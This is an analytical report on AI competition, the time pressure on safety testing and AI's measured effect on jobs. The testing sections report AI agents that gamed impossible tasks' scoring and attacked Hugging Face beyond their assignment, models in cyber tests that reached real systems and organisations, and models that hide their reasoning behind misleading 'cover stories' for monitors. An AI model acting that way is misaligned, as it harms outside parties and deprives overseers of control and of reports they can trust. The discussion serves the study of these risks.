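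Gan's developers choose one speed and keep to it, whereas real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that this can sometimes sustain restraint without any government. In the paper's model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research and institutions improve at a steady speed g, which is slower than the companies' full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits grows with the distance.

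A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find three cases:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and permanent pacing cannot last.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.
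- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and unconditional racing cannot, because even a company whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing. But if the leader slows down and its rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race. If it expected the rival to stop racing after catching up, it would slow down. In such a case the companies share an interest in pacing but lack trust, so an agreement could work even with weak penalties. When the hazard is low, an agreement would need strong penalties, because each company would gain by breaking it.

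Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and developers are more patient. Secrecy undermines it because developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. When the hazard is intermediate, pacing lasts only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies should be open about their internal capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities usually raises the danger.

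The two results differ because Armstrong's teams act only once. Learning that a rival is close can tempt them to take a risk, but they cannot retaliate later. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can retaliate, so the prospect of discovery deters them. Today's developers release models every few weeks and respond to each other's releases, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, while a secret sprint towards a decisive advantage would be closer to Armstrong's.

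The models may also apply to countries, where expectations matter too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that striving to be first could set off a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. They also judge that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If they are right, an American sprint justified by fear of China could prompt China to start racing.

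### How people behaved in a simulated race

Few researchers have tested these theories on people. The main experiment so far builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that model, unsafe developers progress s times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the prize is large and near, developers as a group do better with safe development if the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. But developers who imitate whoever is most successful will develop safely only if that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

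If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where regulation would help. Above 78%, developers are careful anyway, and below 33%, regulation would reduce their average benefits. More competitors widen the dilemma zone. However, the argument against regulating at low risk is based only on the developers' gains and losses, so it would not hold where an accident mainly hurt other people.

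*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how 338 people from 172 pairs played a similar game online. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money.

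A winner who had chosen unsafe development in any round could still lose the whole payoff. The maximum chance of this was set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs, and it was multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who chose it in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing the payoff.

The researchers registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. The first result fits the theory poorly, because 60% lies inside Han and colleagues' dilemma zone and 90% lies above it, although the experiment used somewhat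 different payoffs.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their rival had done so. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just played unsafe. People also tended to take more risk when they were behind.

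The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe development, those further ahead tended to take less risk, but this result was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way.

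Every pair in the experiment competed under the same rules, so the results cannot show how people would have behaved without a rival. The associations between players' moves also don't prove that one player's move caused the other's next one. Two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas in real AI development much of the harm could fall on outsiders. The experiment best supports Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that competitors respond to each other's conduct. People may copy a rival's restraint as well as its recklessness, and players in the experiment were more likely to switch to safe play after a rival made a safe move.

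### The race to the top

In the models discussed so far, competition rewards only speed. Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it can also reward safety. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses "market-like forces" to spread them.

His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field.

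Amodei gives no figures, and he has a stake in the conclusion. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version in September 2023. Some companies later added filters against biological weapons that resembled Anthropic's, and laws in California, New York and the European Union began to require published safety frameworks.

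The timing fits Amodei's account but does not establish it, since governments were also pressing companies on safety in 2023. Even CA23 (2026), who criticizes the company in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 objects that Anthropic's strategy depends on having a lead it can use to work on safety at the crucial moment, and argues that this lead will probably be less than a month.

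The same review describes a limit to the race to the top. Anthropic could introduce its filters alone at a reasonable cost, but it concluded that the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. The third version of its policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to the critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and cited competition as the reason. A defender of the change, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

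Imitation can also spread weaker standards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company will not keep. But it warns that other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Customers push developers toward both more and less caution. In October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. One was to keep its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June while it strengthened safeguards against cyberattacks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He also said that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against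 it. If he is right, some customers pay for less caution. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so holding back one company's model gave defenders months of extra time at most.

These decisions show that a company near the front can choose caution and survive, but not that the market rewarded it. A new test began on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. The technology site InfoQ reported that within hours OpenAI proposed safety principles for the whole industry, though proposing principles is a smaller sacrifice than delaying training for six weeks. If rivals also delay their training, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' view of restraint will look more plausible than Gan's.

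### When each force should win

Rewards for safety are most likely to outweigh the pressure to release quickly when a precaution takes little time and outsiders can see it. Publishing a safety framework and filtering questions about weapons meet both conditions, and these are the practices that spread. Holding back a model for months is a much bigger sacrifice, and outsiders can seldom tell whether the company was being careful or was not ready.

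Staff, customers and investors could reward a developer for each month it waited. By Gan's formula, making the developer as patient as it would be under a common rule would take a monthly reward of roughly 2.7% of its expected final value. This is the gap between the hurdles of 8.25% and 0.25%, divided by the three developers. For a company worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value, the reward would be $27 billion a month, or about $5 billion with Gan's lower estimate of the danger. A good reputation might be worth that much for a few weeks' delay, but hardly for the more than four years between 18 months and 69.

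Reputation could still matter more than this calculation implies if it changed what rivals expected of each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, a leader that slowed down lost only 1.5%, which a modest reward from customers or staff would have offset. One company's visible caution might then be enough to start mutual restraint. It would not be enough in their low-hazard case, so the effect of one company's example depends on how dangerous the companies believe racing to be.

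Nearly all of this theory concerns disasters that would ruin the developers too. Lower wages for young workers or a faulty hiring tool would not ruin them, so a developer deciding whether to wait for evidence about such effects would see almost none of the harm as its own loss. It can easily win goodwill by sharing data with the economists who study these effects. But if the economists find harm and the developer withdraws its product, it would lose customers, who could buy a similar product from a competitor unless a law or common rule applied to competitors too.

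## Safety testing when release dates press

A frontier model first learns from an enormous amount of text. Its developer then trains it by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its attempts at tasks pass automated checks. The developer also adds safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons. The developer's staff test the model, and independent evaluators and government agencies may test it too.

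These outsiders can warn the company, but its leaders decide whether to delay the release. A deadline can cut testing short because much of it comes last. If training runs two weeks late and the launch date doesn't change, the testers have two weeks less to work.

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI's testers had six months to test GPT-4, which the company released in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had only days to test a newer model, o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said that they lacked resources and that the tests had become less thorough, and they blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI for the hurry. One tester called the hurry "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and some researchers said OpenAI no longer rigorously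 tested whether its models could help with biological weapons.

These accounts are the most direct evidence that competition has shortened testing, though they come from unnamed people who worked on one company's models. Although a shorter test can be just as good if the developer has automated it or can reuse what it learned from an earlier model, these testers complained about quality as well as time, and o3 was more capable than GPT-4, so they had more to check.

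A six-month test would be hard to fit into the current release schedule. If Anthropic's testers had begun one on 28 May 2026, the day the company released Claude Opus 4.8, they would have finished in late November, after the company had released two more Opus models.

Outside testers have sometimes had to rely on quick tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026), an independent non-profit evaluator, ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR chose a minimal set, hoping to find the upper limit of the model's abilities quickly. But Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and the set did not reveal that limit. Relying partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

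More days of testing with the same 38 tasks would not have established an upper bound on the model's abilities, because METR needed harder tasks that it had not yet developed. The immediate limit was therefore the science of testing. A race makes this problem worse because new models master the existing hard tasks sooner.

Assessors can take longer when their work is not tied to a launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a month-long pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies would start operating outside their developers' control. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task on its own.) However, the findings describe the models of that month, and Anthropic was ready to release Mythos 5 less than three months later.

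### Government testers

Five major American developers now let the US government test their models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI, the government's testing centre, in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards, so that testers can see what a model might do for someone who got past the usual safeguards.

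The agreements are voluntary and concern national security. Under them, CAISI can tell a company that its new model is unusually good at hacking, but it has no power to stop the release.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests frontier models, and its tests of Mythos 5 show that testing can itself do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The safeguards against hacking were off, and AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access in these tests. More capable models need more secure test environments, which take time to build.

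### Rules that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks make their requirements for tests and safeguards depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirmed the change in risk and announced the adjustment. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework likewise said that the company's adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

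Suppose that three companies all require a safeguard that takes two months to build, and one of them releases a model without it. The second company's policy has a clause that lets it skip the safeguard if a rival has done so, and it releases its own model. The third has a similar clause, can now point to two rivals, and does the same. Because the first company skipped the safeguard, all three models are released without it, even though the second and third companies followed their own rules.

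Such a clause makes sense for some dangers. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company protects few people by withholding the same help. This reasoning does not apply to models that might escape their developers' control, because a second such model adds its own danger.

The clause could also deter companies from rushing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back partly because they expect a rival to speed up if they don't. But the threat works only on a company that has something to lose from a faster race, and a developer far behind the leaders may have very little to lose.

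The third version of Anthropic's policy went further and dropped the commitment to hold back even if competitors did not. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays another criticism from Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, that a weaker framework alongside the policy contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. But employees who want to delay a launch can appeal to a firm commitment more easily than to a general intention to be careful.

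### Two delays at Anthropic

In February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that people might use the model to help create biological weapons. The company was also closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Its testers were at a security conference in California, where they started work in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. They offered to go without sleep and finish within 72 hours.

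Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that he refused, saying "If you do that, you will not do a good job." After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

By his own account, Anthropic's chief executive put a better test ahead of a launch date. But the test took only a few extra days, and the concern had surfaced only when the release was close. Because the result was reassuring, Anthropic never had to decide whether to hold the model back for months.

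Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview and spent months strengthening its safeguards before releasing any Mythos-class model generally. A schedule that allows time only for running the tests leaves none for this work, which takes longest when the tests find problems.

Mowshowitz accepts that this and the other decisions on Amodei's list of sacrifices were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public cannot see. The Mythos delay is still much better evidence of restraint than the few days given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it lasted months and rivals could use the time to catch up.

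### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Two employees of the safety organisation METR and a researcher from another, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

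Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for ways to make the scoring system pass them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment but still took part.

A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About a month earlier, another team had noticed agents going online without permission. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, which may have reinforced the behaviour.

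Weak science explains only part of this failure. The monitoring tool detected the activity, but people misjudged how serious it was. METR studied the agents' behaviour more than the company's decisions, so its investigation cannot establish whether a deadline influenced that judgement.

The investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact confidential details, although METR reported no important redactions beyond those it described. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The agents had produced so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators also acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stood by the report's conclusions.

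In its own tests, Anthropic found similar but less severe incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Haste can also weaken the search for such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found three cases. It used AI agents for the search, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and missed a set of records. In August it found a fourth incident in that set, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

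*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns against treating the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure. Incidents at other companies support this warning, but they fit two explanations equally well. The companies may all have been hurrying, or they may all have been using test environments that suited weaker models. They are all in the race, so there is no unhurried frontier developer to compare them with.

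Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the attack, OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models it meant to release, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It also delayed Astra, a model that it thought might have reached the framework's critical level of hacking ability. The attack slowed OpenAI only briefly. The delay to Astra was still in force on 26 August, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the first week of September.

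### What reviewers could conclude about Anthropic

Anthropic published a report in August 2026 on the risks from its models as of 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

In October, METR published its verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version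 made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. If the reviewers are right about why the risk was low, their finding will become less reassuring as the models improve. Faster progress then leaves less time to develop methods that could detect misalignment in a more dangerous model.

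METR had more access when it reviewed the same report's section on the risk that AI will automate research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR published this judgement on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerned, and Anthropic had released Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

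The delay matters because METR has disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A reviewer who finds a weak argument three months later can improve the next report, but by then the company has already acted on the first one.

Some shortfalls have little to do with the pace or science of testing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also disclosed in its August report that its filters against biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors during the eleven months up to April 2026. Testers could have examined the filters themselves for months without noticing that the company had left them off in one part of its operations.

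### Warnings from inside the companies

Employees see more of a company's testing than outsiders do. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, accusing both of racing towards AI that improves itself. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) also quotes the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people.

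Coxon blamed the race, while Hubinger described a gap in the science. Hubinger also put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Mok objects that such numbers are subjective estimates, even when they come from the best experts. The experts' reports of what the companies have and have not worked out are stronger evidence than their forecasts.

Some senior figures shared the concern. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in early September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

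By November, the doubts were about models the companies had not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

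OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company disputed that the technical problems remain unsolved.

Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Testers have relied on reading the steps a model writes down before it acts, and such concealment weakens that method. If a model conceals its reasoning whenever it detects a test, running the same test for six months instead of six days may reveal nothing more.

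Extra time could still help researchers invent better tests. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two spent studying it could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, the weakness of the science is a reason to slow down, but competition makes that extra time hard to get.

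Some employees favor keeping the most capable models inside the companies and selling only limited access to their capabilities. That would relieve the pressure of a release date. But Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. Keeping models internal would also remove the occasion on which outsiders now test most models, unless embedded evaluators had continuing access to the company.

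## Measuring the effects on employment

Unlike safety testers, economists studying how a model affects jobs have to wait until employers have used it and changed whom they hire. They must then separate that change from the effects of everything else happening in the economy. They have several ways of doing this, each of which misses something, and they still disagree about how much AI has affected employment.

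### What AI could do and what people use it for

Most studies start by scoring how exposed each occupation is to AI. O*NET, an American database, lists the tasks in around 800 occupations, and researchers have rated each task by whether a language model could in theory at least halve the time it takes. Economists combine the ratings into a score for each occupation, sort occupations into fifths from least to most exposed, and compare employment across the fifths.

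An occupation can score high for exposure to AI even if none of its employers has bought an AI tool. The most widely used ratings also rely on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Allwork.Space's *Anthropic's Top Economist Explains What AI's Rapid Skills Growth Means* (2026) describes a widening gap between how organisations use AI and what it can do, which is up to 94% of the tasks in some jobs.

Usage logs show more directly which tasks people do with AI. For its Economic Index, Anthropic matches anonymised conversations with its model Claude to O*NET tasks and classifies the use as automation, where Claude does the work, or augmentation, where Claude helps a person do it. The logs and the scores broadly agree. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), tasks rated as fully doable by a language model alone account for 68% of Claude's use, and tasks rated as unsuitable account for 3%.

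Companies can report on their usage logs quickly. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on how people had used Claude in November 2025. But the company had released Claude Opus 4.5 in between, so the report did not cover its newest model.

A more serious limitation is that a log records only the conversation. It can show an accountant asking Claude to check some figures, but not whether the firm then hired fewer accountants. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked "visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions", and it has begun surveying users about their work. The survey still leaves out people who use only other companies' models or no AI at all.

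### Young workers on the payroll

Payroll records show whom employers hire. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. They follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

They find no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%.

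Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Departures, including dismissals, fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed jobs.

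Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared employment with Anthropic's usage logs. Among young workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation, and the association was weaker among older workers. They found no such decline for augmentation. One possible explanation is that AI replaces knowledge people learn from textbooks more easily than knowledge they gain from experience.

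The headline figure has changed partly because the method has. Earlier versions of the study gave relative declines of 13% and then 16%, after adjusting for changes at each firm. The 19% figure is a simpler comparison without that adjustment. Measured the same way, the gap was 15% eleven months earlier, in July 2025. After the researchers improved their data, the adjusted estimates still showed a relative decline, but its size depended more on how they did the calculation.

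### Interest rates, remote work and education

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and firms often respond by hiring less. If the occupations most exposed to AI were also the most sensitive to interest rates, employment of young workers in them would have fallen relative to other occupations even without AI.

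Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. For young workers, the gap in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI was 17.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 17.8 after it. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the sensitivity measure is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

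Adjusting for remote work leaves a gap of 15 to 17 points, depending on the measure. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work explained much more of the pattern. The Stanford researchers repeated that analysis as closely as they could on payroll data and still found a link with AI exposure, so the choice of data seems to matter.

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about 9 points, and in a second version of the sample it leaves about 6 points, which could be due to chance. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that students learn at college, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. But if graduates were struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, it corrects an error in the estimate. The payroll records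 are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 points on their less exposed peers early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain, and by November 2022 exposed workers were roughly back at their level of 2018 and 2019. AI is a plausible explanation for the other 17 points, but the researchers present their findings as descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

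### Why national surveys find less

Official unemployment figures come from the Current Population Survey, which covers 60,000 eligible households a month. In a report to Congress on modernising the survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) said that the sample is the same size as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61%. Response rates have fallen from just over 90% to below 70% in 15 years. A change in fewer than 50 answers could now move the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. The survey can detect a recession, but it includes too few 23-year-old customer service workers to track their employment reliably.

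The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looks for signs of disruption across the whole labour market. According to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people's jobs*, the lab's researchers compare recent changes in the mix of occupations with those that followed the arrival of personal computers and the internet. They also check whether unemployed people increasingly come from occupations exposed to AI. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that they found no such pattern in October 2025. Their analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, as reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

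Yale's result is compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. A shortfall of 21 jobs per 100 among those exposed workers is about 12% of the age group's employment (0.57 × 21) and at most 1.2% of all employment in the sample. A study of the whole labour market could easily miss a change that small.

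The evidence on recent graduates conflicts more directly. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the household survey for June, July and August 2026. They found that graduate unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not qualify as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly that summer either.

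In the same month, a Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reported that initial employment had fallen by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the new graduates most exposed to AI. Moves into lower-paying sectors explain part of the fall in earnings. Both studies could be right, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop does not count as unemployed. That graduate would not be counted in programmers' base pay either, which may be why pay in the ADP data looks stable. Still, the household survey may be too small to detect a modest rise in unemployment.

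The payroll data could also exaggerate the problem. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and about 30% of it lacks job titles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, another official household survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the survey, which was within the margin of error.

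French evidence supports the finding about hiring. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues), published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Contract terminations also fell, and firms that used AI intensively showed no clear difference in total employment. In the United States, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment.

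*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from the payroll study. Edlich and Slok, researchers at the investment firm Apollo, ranked 321 occupations by Anthropic's usage data. In highly exposed occupations, they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. Their headline estimate pools workers of all ages, so it could hide a fall among the youngest. They also define exposure and pay differently from the payroll study. Neither result refutes the other until researchers compare the same workers using the same definitions.

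### Asking employers and workers

Employers should know why they cut a job, but they have incentives to misreport the reason. Particle's *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It* reports that American technology firms announced 81,747 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and cited AI for nearly half. It also reports the view that automation has become a catch-all excuse. Critics call this practice "AI washing". Blaming AI may please investors more than admitting to weak sales or earlier overhiring.

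A company can also leave AI out of its explanation. According to Briefly, a news digest, Amazon cut more than 30,000 roles over a few months starting in October 2025 while expanding its use of AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy. Outsiders cannot tell from such statements how many of the jobs would have survived without AI.

Workers may not know the reason either. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3%, fewer than 40 people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said AI had helped them win a promotion or other advancement. A graduate who hasn't found work has no lost job to report and cannot know that a firm decided not to advertise a post.

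In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. CIO Dive reported that the draft required figures within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Three members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026 (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026).

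A second bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. It would also add questions about AI to federal surveys. Its sponsors were still seeking support at a Senate hearing in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

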